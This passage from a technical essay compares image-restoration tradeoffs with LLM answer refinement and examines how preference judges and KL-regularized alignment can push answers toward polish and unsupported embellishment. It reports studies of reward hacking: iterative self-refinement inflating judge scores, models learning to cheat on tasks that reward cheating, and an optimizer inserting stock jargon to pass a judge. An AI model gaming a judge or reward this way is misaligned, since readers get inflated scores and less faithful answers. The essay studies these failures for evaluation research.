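The last row is the most worrying. This version scores higher than the untuned restorer on both PSNR and MUSIQ, one metric of each kind, as Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting. Yet it has by far the worst hallucination score in the table, and its LPIPS also got worse, rising from 0.319 to 0.435. The restorer probably learned to produce detail that MUSIQ rates highly and that adds little squared error. This would be *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure.

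*FinPercep-RM* (2025) attributes reward hacking in restoration to judges that give one score for a whole image and miss small local defects. The reward model it proposes also maps the location and severity of defects.

Ryou and colleagues used VHA+, their fast predictor of hallucination, in a similar way. They added VHA+ and MUSIQ terms to the original training loss of VOSR, a generative restorer. On RealSR, PSNR rose from 23.77 to 24.29 dB and MUSIQ from 70.0 to 71.0, while LPIPS fell from 0.286 to 0.282. Every reported metric improved on both RealSR and a second set of real photographs.

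Hallucination probably fell less than the training score implies. VHA+, the predictor used as that score, fell by 31% on RealSR and 34% on the second set, but VHA, the measure it predicts, fell by only 7% and 5%.

Neither result contradicts the perception-distortion theorem if the restorers started short of the best attainable tradeoff between accuracy and perceptual quality. VOSR could then improve in both. So could SeeSR and PASD, if LPIPS is the measure of distortion. If squared error is the measure, they lost accuracy as their quality improved, which is the usual tradeoff. Further training of this kind should eventually reach a point where neither accuracy nor quality can improve without the other getting worse.

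### Manifold drift

In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose a general explanation for reward hacking in image generators. They study flow models, which turn random noise into an image by moving it along a learned path. The images the pretrained model can produce form a set $\mathcal{M}_0$, called the *manifold*. Manifold drift occurs when the tuned model produces images outside this set.

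In the theory behind DPO, the ideal tuned model is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the pretrained model and $r$ is the reward. An image with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterward, so ideal tuning only makes some of the existing images more likely and others less so. In practice, exact probabilities are too expensive to compute for flow models, and training uses reconstruction errors instead, as in the DPO loss above. A model can lower that loss by getting worse at reconstructing losers, and nothing in the loss keeps the resulting changes inside $\mathcal{M}_0$.

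Han and colleagues prove that a small training step moves an output off the manifold if part of that movement is perpendicular to the manifold. This is close to true by definition, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show that every DPO update causes drift, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

In a toy experiment, the "images" were points on a curved surface with two preferred regions. One setting of DPO put 92% of the samples in the preferred regions, but none stayed on the surface. A weaker setting kept 88% on the surface but put only 43% in the preferred regions. Han and colleagues' method, ThermoDPO, adds a penalty for reconstructing winners badly, and reached 92.7% in the preferred regions and 92.2% on the surface. Training only on the winners did nearly as well, with 93.6% in the preferred regions and 88.3% on the surface, and these figures rose to 97.5% and 96.5% after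 ten times as many steps.

They then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-M, a text-to-image model, on pairs ranked by how accurately software could read the requested words in the image. DPO raised the text-reading score from 0.59 to 0.70. But the score from HPSv3, a predictor of human preference that was not used in training, fell from 8.68 to 6.83, and the score on a test of whether the image matches the prompt fell from 0.63 to 0.46. ThermoDPO raised all three, to 0.87, 9.46 and 0.65. Training only on winners raised the text-reading score less than ThermoDPO did, to 0.74, but did better on the other two measures.

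The human evaluation is much weaker evidence. Its only rater, one of the paper's authors, compared images for 30 prompts and rated text accuracy and visual quality separately. Han and colleagues report that ThermoDPO was generally better on visual quality and competitive on text accuracy.

The mechanism could well affect restorers, since *DP2O-SR* and *FoA-SR* use the same kind of loss, and C-FLUX and FLUX.2-dev are both flow models. Drift might explain why FID got worse for the Aesthetic adapter, but Algarni and Ju didn't test for it.

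However, a text prompt has no single true image, so these experiments can't measure whether tuning makes a restoration less accurate. Staying on the manifold wouldn't guarantee an accurate restoration, since a natural-looking picture of a bass guitar can still show the wrong logo.

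## Whether the image result applies to text

To apply the perception-distortion theorem to refined text, we can treat the correct or intended answer as the true image, the prompt plus the draft as the damaged input, the refiner as the restorer, and answers that judges rate highly as natural images. The first three matches are loose but workable. The fourth is more of a problem because the mix of answers that judges rate highly may differ from the mix of correct answers. Faithfulness can then fall far more than the image result allows.

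### Truth, observation and restorer

Many good answers to a question differ only in wording. For example, "The east wing reopens in spring" and "The east wing will be open again in spring" say the same thing. A sensible measure of distortion would treat them as equal, so several refiners could tie for the most accurate. When restorers tie, Blau and Michaeli's theorem guarantees only that at least one of them has the wrong output distribution. Another may have the right one, so a refiner can often choose the wording a judge prefers without making the content less accurate.

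The theorem also requires the observation to leave some doubt about the truth. The museum's notice leaves no doubt that the museum has announced a reopening in spring. A refiner could therefore be perfectly faithful to the notice and as friendly as the judge likes without writing "early April". The theorem becomes relevant when the refiner has to guess, for example when a user asks a factual question without providing a source. It is of little use for a request such as "write me a poem", which has no correct answer to distort.

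The proof works for any joint distribution of truth and observation, so it matters less that a draft isn't a damaged copy of the correct answer in the way a blurred picture is of a sharp one. But the difference does affect how useful a draft is. If the base model received only the prompt, its draft adds no information about what the user meant. It can still contain facts the base model learned in training, so a small refiner that discards a draft from GPT-4o may be discarding facts that the refiner doesn't have.

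The theorem limits even a restorer that uses its input perfectly. Real refiners may be so far from that limit that it explains few of their mistakes.

Translation provides the best evidence that such a limit matters for text. Flamich and colleagues call a translation system perfectly natural if no observer could tell its output from ordinary writing in the target language. They prove that requiring more naturalness can't raise the best attainable accuracy.

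To estimate the curve, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in a 2024 competition's test set. They scored accuracy with two standard translation metrics, and naturalness by how predictable the text was to a small language model. They then weighted the two scores in many different ways and, for each weighting, picked the translation of every sentence with the highest weighted sum. The average scores formed a curve of the predicted shape, but this is weak confirmation, because picking translations this way always produces such a curve. It is more informative that the curve covered a range instead of shrinking to a single point.

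The human ratings are more persuasive. Among the weaker systems in the competition, those that preserved meaning better also read more fluently. Among the best systems, the relationship reversed, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese. One company's system, which had been tuned for an accuracy metric, scored well on meaning but lost fluency.

### A judge with a different target

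A fluent text doesn't necessarily get a high preference score, and neither fluency nor a high score guarantees that it's true. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that limits what a model can reveal about its training data. The private models often wrote more fluent text, measured by how well a language model could predict it, but the ordinary model scored higher for factual accuracy. Across individual texts, predictability didn't indicate accuracy.

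The image theorem measures quality by comparing the distribution of outputs with the distribution of true images, whereas a judge usually reads the prompt and scores one answer at a time. Flamich and colleagues show that averaging such scores can approximate a distance between distributions, but only if text from the target distribution always gets a perfect score. A reward model has no perfect score, so it can rate a padded answer above every answer a careful expert would write.

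Judges do seem to reward different qualities than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models' choices conflicted with people's more than half the time when the paired responses differed in vagueness or jargon, and about 15% of the time when they differed in structure, such as the use of lists.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) provides related evidence from inside models. It studies preference training that adjusts a model's internal features, some related to style and others to alignment goals. In a model with two billion parameters, the share of style features rose 155% above its baseline, while the share of alignment features fell by 44%. Switching off a style feature also hurt the training objective nearly 37 times as much, on average, as switching off an alignment feature. In a model with nine billion parameters, it hurt the objective nearly 6 times as much.

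Suppose a judge is fully satisfied only when the outputs have some distribution $Q$. When $Q$ is the distribution of the truth, the closed-form result of Freirich and colleagues gives the lowest possible squared error. The extension below to other choices of $Q$ isn't in their paper, but their proof also works there with small changes.

Let $X^*$ again be the posterior mean and $D^*$ its squared error. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein-2 distance from the distribution of $X^*$ to $Q$, and let $P$ be the largest distance from $Q$ that the judge will accept. The earlier argument about departures from the posterior mean still holds, with $Q$ in place of the true distribution, so the added error is at least $(W - P)^2$. A blend reaches this minimum if its natural-looking part is replaced by draws from $Q$, matched to the values of $X^*$ as closely as possible. The lowest attainable error is therefore

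$$D_Q(P) = D^* + (W - P)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \le P \le W$$

The formula looks almost the same as before, but the factor-of-two limit no longer holds. That limit came from pairing each true image with its own posterior mean. The average squared difference between them is $D^*$, so the squared distance between their distributions can't exceed $D^*$. If the target is $Q$ instead of the distribution of true images, that pairing doesn't limit $W$, which can be any size.

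In the earlier Gaussian example, $D^*$ is 0.5 and matching the true distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, raises the error only to 0.586. Now let $Q$ have mean 1 and variance 1. Then

$$W^2 = 1^2 + (1 - \sqrt{0.5})^2 \approx 1.086$$

and the error at $P = 0$ is about 1.586, more than three times $D^*$. The best restorer stretches the posterior mean as before and then adds 1 to every output, whatever the reading was. The textual equivalent is a judge who wants every answer to be a little more specific than the facts allow. With a target mean of 3, the error would be 9.586.

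This may also change how we read the earlier results for the Aesthetic restorer. Its squared error was about 2.5 times that of the Faithful version, which is more than is necessary for any restorer whose target is natural images. That much error could be unavoidable if its judges' target is something other than natural images.

Squared error is only a proxy for how much two texts differ in content. No sentence is the average of one that says "3 April" and one that says "20 May", and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of an answer. *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (Freirich, Weinberger and Meir, 2024) studies a setting closer to text, with a finite list of possible outputs and any measure of distortion. In that setting, the tradeoff curve is made of straight segments rather than quadratic.

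Suppose a refiner can't distinguish between a set of cases. In 80% of them the correct answer is that no date is available, and in the other 20% it is 3 April. A refiner that never gives a date is wrong 20% of the time. One that gives the date in a random 20% of its answers gives each answer in the right proportion, but it is wrong 32% of the time.

A refiner halfway between them, which gives the date in 10% of its answers, is wrong 26% of the time. Half of the improvement therefore brings half of the extra error, while the quadratic formula predicts only a quarter. If the judge always wanted a date, the error would rise to 80%, four times the minimum.

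### What the usual alignment objective does to content

The extension takes the judge's target as given. The standard theory of alignment supplies one, because it predicts which distribution of answers best balances a reward $r$ against distance from the base model $\pi_0$. The objective is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

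where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. According to Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, many alignment methods are attempts to solve this problem, and Chen and colleagues use it to justify DiffPO. The solution is the formula given earlier for ideal tuning with DPO, written out in full:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

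where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. Dymetman notes that researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modeling arrived at this formula largely independently.

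*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the procedure as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. This evidence reflects the judge's preferences, so a correct answer gains probability only if the judge rewards it or something that tends to come with it.

An invented example shows what that can do to content. Suppose the base model's answers to a question are either plain or polished, and either faithful or embellished with unsupported detail. The judge gives 1 point for polish and 0.5 for embellishment, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A polished, embellished answer scores 1.5, so its probability is multiplied by $e^3 \approx 20$ before rescaling, while a plain, faithful answer scores 0 and has its probability multiplied by 1.

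| | Base model | Polish and embellishment rewarded | Only polish rewarded | Only faithful answers polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, faithful | 60% | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Polished, faithful | 20% | 34% | 51% | 68% |
| Plain, embellished | 10% | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| Polished, embellished | 10% | 46% | 25% | 10% |
| All embellished answers | 20% | 52% | 29% | 20% |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

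Embellished answers rise from 20% to 52% of the total, although embellishment is rewarded only half as much as polish. The final share would be 35% if $\beta$ were 1, and 78% if $\beta$ were 0.25.

Even when the judge doesn't reward embellishment, the share of answers containing it rises from 20% to 29%. In the base model, a third of the polished answers contain embellishment, compared with a seventh of the plain ones. Rewarding polish raises the share of polished answers from 30% to 76%, and therefore also increases embellishment. If embellishment were equally common in both styles, its share would stay at 20%.

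In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report that changing the reward for one feature affected others. They retrained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to score highly with a reward model, and in some runs deducted points for length. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

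Lamparth and colleagues explain that the reward model's biases are correlated, so blocking one shifts the optimization pressure to another. Part of the effect may occur simply because a short answer has less room for hedging. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that only moves the bias elsewhere, so a developer has to examine the answers the model gives after optimization and track several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to establish success.

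A separate refiner may change content even more than the formula predicts, because it can write things the base model would almost never write.

### Why KL divergence can't reveal content drift

According to Beirami and colleagues, the usual reason for wanting a small KL divergence is that the model then largely keeps its original capabilities. That may be true of capabilities in general, but very different changes in content can occur at the same divergence.

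The last column of the table shows a refiner that polished many of the plain, faithful answers without changing their content. Polished, faithful answers rise to 68.4%, while embellished answers stay at 20%. The KL divergence is 0.65 nats, the same as for the refiner that raised embellished answers to 52%, and the overall shares of polished answers are almost the same, at 78% and 80%. KL divergence and the amount of polish therefore barely distinguish the two refiners.

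Content can change even when the KL divergence is zero. For example, a refiner that discards every draft and samples a fresh answer from the base model has exactly the base model's output distribution, so the divergence is zero, but 20% of the faithful drafts are replaced by embellished answers. KL divergence doesn't measure this drift because it compares collections of answers rather than each draft with its rewrite.

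Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, make a related criticism. They imagine a model that identifies a small cat in a picture. One retrained version favors "kitten" and another favors "table". The first is closer in meaning to the original, but KL divergence and closely related measures can't capture this difference because they compare each word's probability regardless of its meaning.

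Na and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a Wasserstein distance, which penalizes moving probability to a similar word less than moving it to an unrelated one. In a test of dialogue, the Wasserstein distance won more comparisons than the KL penalty. It wouldn't necessarily protect facts, because "April" and "May" are similar words but would send the museum visitor on different dates.

The same limitation affects best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the base model writes $n$ answers and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. Researchers long used a simple formula for its divergence from the base model, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound:

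$$\text{KL} \le \ln n - \frac{n - 1}{n}$$

For $n = 4$, the bound is about 0.636 nats. They also give the exact probability of each output. An answer is the best of $n$ if every sample scores at or below it and at least one sample is that answer. If a fraction $F$ of the base model's answers score at or below it and a fraction $F^-$ score strictly below it, its probability of being the output is $F^n - (F^-)^n$.

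In the example where the judge rewards both polish and embellishment, 90% of the base model's answers score below a polished, embellished one. The best of four drafts is therefore polished and embellished with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$, and plain and embellished with probability $0.7^4 - 0.6^4 \approx 11\%$. Choosing the best of four raises the embellished share from 20% to 45%. The actual divergence is 0.54 nats, which is within the bound.

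If the judge instead ranks every faithful answer above every embellished one, an embellished answer can win only if all four drafts contain embellishment, which happens $0.2^4 = 0.16\%$ of the time. The bound is 0.636 nats for both judges because it depends only on $n$.

The bound can be far too high when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $n$ becomes. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound is close to the true value for long texts, where any particular answer is very unlikely, as long as $n$ isn't too large. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the bound to relate best-of-$n$ sampling to the exponential solution.

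The bound doesn't cover most refinement methods, even as a limit on divergence, because its proof requires the candidates to be independent samples from the base model. In test-time preference optimization, the later candidates are rewrites that respond to a critique, so counting all 15 candidates as $n$ would be a mistake.

### When preference and faithfulness can improve together

Refinement does not inevitably reduce faithfulness. Many drafts are poor enough that a refiner can improve both faithfulness and preference scores, as happened among the weaker image restorers and translation systems.

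The four-answer example suggests one reason. Suppose plain answers are embellished more often than polished ones, so that plain, embellished answers make up 18% of the base model's output and polished, embellished answers make up 2%, still 20% in total. Rewarding polish alone, with $\beta$ still at 0.5, then lowers the embellished share to 14%. A preference for polish can therefore help or hurt faithfulness, depending on whether unsupported claims tend to appear in plain or polished answers.

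A refiner can also have more information than the base model. The theorem assumes a fixed observation, but the limit depends on how much that observation reveals. In one of Blau and Michaeli's examples, the tradeoff gets worse as noise increases. A refiner that searches the web, runs a calculation or reads a document the base model didn't have has a better observation, so a different tradeoff curve applies.

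If the restorer in the Gaussian example gets a second, equally noisy reading of the same signal, averaging the two readings halves the variance of the noise.

| What the restorer sees | Lowest possible error | Error when matching the true distribution | Error when matching a judge's target with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy reading | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.586 |
| Two noisy readings | 0.333 | 0.367 | 1.367 |
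| The signal itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two readings, a restorer can produce outputs that have exactly the right distribution with an error of 0.367. The most accurate restorer with one reading has an error of 0.5, so the second reading has improved both accuracy and naturalness.

However, more information can't correct a judge with the wrong target. Even a restorer that sees the signal itself has to add 1 to every output to satisfy this judge. Similarly, a refiner with the museum's full building schedule wouldn't need to guess, but if the schedule gave no date either, a judge who wanted one would still prefer an invented date to none.

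The remaining option is to change what the judge rewards. Flamich and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate system is also perfectly natural if its own outputs define what counts as natural. They reject this definition for translation, because good English shouldn't depend on which language the original was in. In alignment, however, developers may well want the judge's target to depend on the source and to include plain admissions that the source gives no date. In the extension above, the most accurate answers would then satisfy the judge, so $W$ would be zero and there would be no tradeoff.

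Even a judge with only a rough sense of what the source supports could help. In the original four-answer example, where polish earns 1 point, a penalty of about 0.24 points for embellishment is enough to keep embellished answers at 20% of the total. A 1-point penalty lowers their share to 5%, while the share of polished answers still rises from 30% to 72%.

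## When a judge's score rises and readers' ratings do not

Refinement can raise an answer's score with a judge without making the answer better for its readers. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found this in an early experiment on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 acted as the judge, scoring an essay and suggesting improvements, and another copy acted as the author and rewrote it.

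The scoring guide covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, each scored from 1 to 10, followed by an overall score. Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to rate the essays using the same guide. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same series of rewrites.

The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. This is reward hacking without training, since GPT-3.5's weights never changed.

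### What the judge and the author had both seen

Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the same essays one at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback, and those scores stayed close to the human ratings. Only the judge that had taken part in the dialogue gave inflated scores, so a general tendency of GPT-3.5 to score high doesn't by itself explain the inflation.

They also varied how much of the dialogue each copy could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores and the human ratings diverged, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The total amount of history can't explain this, because the unequal settings included more history than the setting where both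 saw one round, which did show a gap. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge misread the scoring guide in the same ways because they are the same model, so the rewrites move toward text that both overrate. This can't be the whole explanation, since the judge that didn't see the dialogue was also GPT-3.5 and didn't overrate the essays.

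A judge that has seen the dialogue might also score an essay higher because the author followed its advice. In one published example, the judge's feedback is to reflect more deeply on leadership. The author adds two sentences about building trust and inspiring others, and the depth score rises from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returns the essay unchanged, but the depth score falls to 8 and the detail score falls from 9 to 7, so individual scores are also noisy. However, judges in the unequal settings could see earlier advice too, so this doesn't explain why the gap is smaller there.

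Some of the improvement was real, since human ratings of grammar and punctuation kept rising along with the judge's. Human ratings of the other qualities leveled off after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds.

GPT-4 also overrated its own rewrites, but human ratings rose in the later rounds instead of falling. But *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) found that more capable OpenAI models learned to cheat more often when they reflected repeatedly on tasks that rewarded only cheating.

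### Shared errors in newer models

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested the idea of shared errors on Google's Gemini 3 models. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model write four flawed versions of each, every version with a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each of the 2,000 flawed answers twice, once with a short note on how to fix the error and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions.

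Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the note and 86.3% without it. Yet the judge preferred the revision made without the note in 37.8% of the comparisons and the one made with it in 27.2%. The rest were ties.

That preference could be reasonable when both revisions had fixed the error. But in 205 cases, only the revision made with the note had fixed it. The judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time and the uncorrected one 39.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually recognize the errors, since it preferred the original answer to the flawed one in at least 96.6% of comparisons for every kind of error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without the note had more style changes and fewer content changes, and conclude that the judge favors stylistic polish.

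They also tested whether a model is worse at judging revisions when it struggles to fix the error itself. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, only one of which had fixed the error. Flash chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the note. This fits the explanation of shared errors, although answers to some questions may be harder both to revise and to judge.

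A stronger judge helps if it is sufficiently more capable than the model that wrote the revisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in about 81% of cases on Qwen3-8B's revisions, compared with 68% for Qwen3-8B itself. On Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, Pro did no better than Flash, and both chose correctly only about 55% of the time.

These experiments measure the judge against known errors, not readers' ratings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revisions, but the answers were too long and technical. They also repeated the main test with complaints from real conversations, and the judge chose the revision that addressed the complaint in only 34% of 215 cases. That figure is less certain because the automatic check for whether a revision addressed the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators.

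Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. To keep accuracy low, the study required an answer format that left little room for reasoning. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training.

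Training on verdicts isn't the same as refining an answer, but Zhou found a similar pattern in code and competition math when the judge only selected the best of several answers. The possible damage depends on how many answers are wrong. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy is then

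$$(1 - a)f - a\,m$$

The gap can't exceed $1 - a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 percentage points, and it reached about 74. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was about 9 points.

The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This works for questions with a single correct answer, but an application essay has no single correct version that a judge could commit to in advance.

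### Asking for a better response

Much of the gain in preference scores may not depend on feedback. In *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM using Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the same instruction, "Please generate a better response", for every question. They call the improvement *inference-free self-refinement* because the model doesn't need to generate a critique of its answer first.

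The table shows judged win rates, with the model's ordinary first answer as the 50% baseline. In the middle column, the model received the instruction along with the question, without a first answer to improve on.

| Model | First answer | Question + instruction | Question + first answer + instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50.0% | 70.6% | 87.0% |
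| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 73.2% | 95.2% |

The answers may actually be better. A model's first answer may not be the best it can produce, and the instruction may prompt it to explain more or add something it left out. Showing the model its first answer gives it something specific to improve, which would explain the higher rates in the last column.

The other reading is that models have learned from preference training what judges reward, and they produce more of it when asked for a "better" answer. In one example, a user asks what runs around the whole yard without moving. The model first answers "A fence." When asked for a better answer, it explains that a fence encloses the yard and provides a boundary, and that it "runs around" the yard without moving. The answer is still a fence, and whether the explanation improves it depends on the reader.

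Ma and colleagues also measured how the instruction affects the next word. After "A fence", a model trained on preferences ended the sentence with a period 80% of the time without the instruction and 50% with it, so the instruction made the model more likely to keep writing.

The wording of the instruction also affects the score. In another test, the first answers from a preference-trained Llama-3-8B won 56.7% of comparisons. Asking for a "better" response raised this to 58.3%, asking for "another" raised it to 57.0%, and asking for a "worse" one lowered it to 54.5%. The model can clearly predict the judge's preferences to some extent, but this result is compatible with both readings.

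The improvement looks much smaller in the reward scores than in the win rates. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score rose from 3.71 to 3.83 when the model saw its first answer and the instruction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.12 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, far below the reported 77.1%. Either the two judges give different estimates of the improvement or the reward scores don't follow the Bradley-Terry scale.

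The learned-preference reading probably explains at least part of the gain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to receive higher ratings and that their measures may not match genuine human preferences. They didn't run a blind comparison in which human readers judged answers of similar length, which would help to separate the two readings.

### Features that raise scores by themselves

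A judge may give longer answers higher scores because they contain more of what the user needs, so the higher scores don't by themselves show bias. To measure bias, researchers have to change one feature while keeping quality the same, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does in its test pairs.

Newer judges don't seem to be much less biased than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges and counted how many more verdicts changed than chance would explain. The median language-model judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

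Formatting can raise a judge's score more than it raises readers' ratings. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with text in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges chose the Markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time. The human figure comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Length may matter more than formatting, since *WorldPM* (2025), a paper on a large preference model, controlled for both and found that length was the main factor.

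Detail can mislead a judge even when it is given the evidence. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right in more than 65%. A judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would have been right in 68%. When the more informative answer was wrong in half of the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance.

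Confidence is harder to separate from the other features because penalizing length can also make answers more confident, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

An optimizer can also find features that its designers never thought to test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that identified defects and explained its reasons, with a language model judging the explanations. An optimizer rewrote the system's instructions to improve its scores. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain technical terms, so the optimizer added a stock introduction full of them to every explanation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that this raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

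Adjusting the judge to match human labels didn't reliably prevent such problems. In the same project, the developers tuned a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with people on 80% of a small sample, but it agreed with them on only 51.9% of the full set.

Stronger judges may resist cruder tricks. *RLSR* (2025) found that deceptive formatting and misleading calculations easily fooled small judges but not GPT-4o. However, the Gemini 3 experiments showed a subtler preference for polish, which suggests that this resistance has limits.

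### What length-controlled win rates correct

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as its rival's. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) gives the formula for the version in AlpacaEval 2:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\alpha \tanh(\Delta) + \beta d + \gamma\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta$ is the standardized difference in length, $d$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\gamma$ is the model's advantage apart from length and difficulty. The evaluator fits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the judge's choices, sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages the predicted win rates.

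As an invented example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.2, the difficulty term is zero and refined answers are one standard unit longer than the answers they are compared with. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.96)$, or 72%. If the answers were equally long, it would be $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

Correcting for length can change whether a method appears to improve a model. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) compared several ways of training a small model on preferences. Most raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled one. Even the best method had a raw win rate of about 36% but a length-controlled rate of only about 17%.

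However, the formula corrects only for length. If refinement adds bullet points or confident wording, any advantage from these is included in $\gamma$ as if it were quality. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average after training, so a correction for length wouldn't have exposed them. The formula can also underrate an answer that is longer because it includes something useful.

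The correction also comes too late to affect which answer a refiner produces. Methods such as TPO select among several answers to one question, and a longer one tends to be selected if the reward model favors length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that in best-of-$n$ sampling, removing the correlation between length and reward across all questions can leave a correlation among the answers to each question, which is what affects selection. After one correction across all questions, the average correlation within questions was still 0.116. A method that corrects within each question reduced it to 0.035.

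### Gains that people confirm

Refinement can also produce improvements that human readers recognize. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) had a language model write stories based on proverbs and revise them after feedback. Three expert annotators compared 40 pairs of first and final drafts without knowing which was which, and all three preferred the final drafts overall. Most people also preferred Aligner's corrections to the original answers, as described earlier.

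A judge may be reliable about some qualities of specialized work but not others. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 draft patent applications from scientific reports and revise them over several rounds. A language-model judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five qualities. In some runs, GPT-5.6 received the judge's report before each revision, and in others it was only asked to improve the draft.

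At the fastest reasoning setting, the average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the judge's reports and to 6.33 with only the general request. The general request produced about 70% of the gain, much as the fixed instruction did in Ma and colleagues' experiments. At a slower setting, the score rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the reports and to 6.73 with the general request, or about half of the gain. Some of the reports' advantage may come from telling the drafting model what the judge looks for.

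A patent attorney then scored 22 of the drafts on the same five qualities. The judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the attorney's and were 1.85 points higher on average. The agreement varied widely:

| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's average score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
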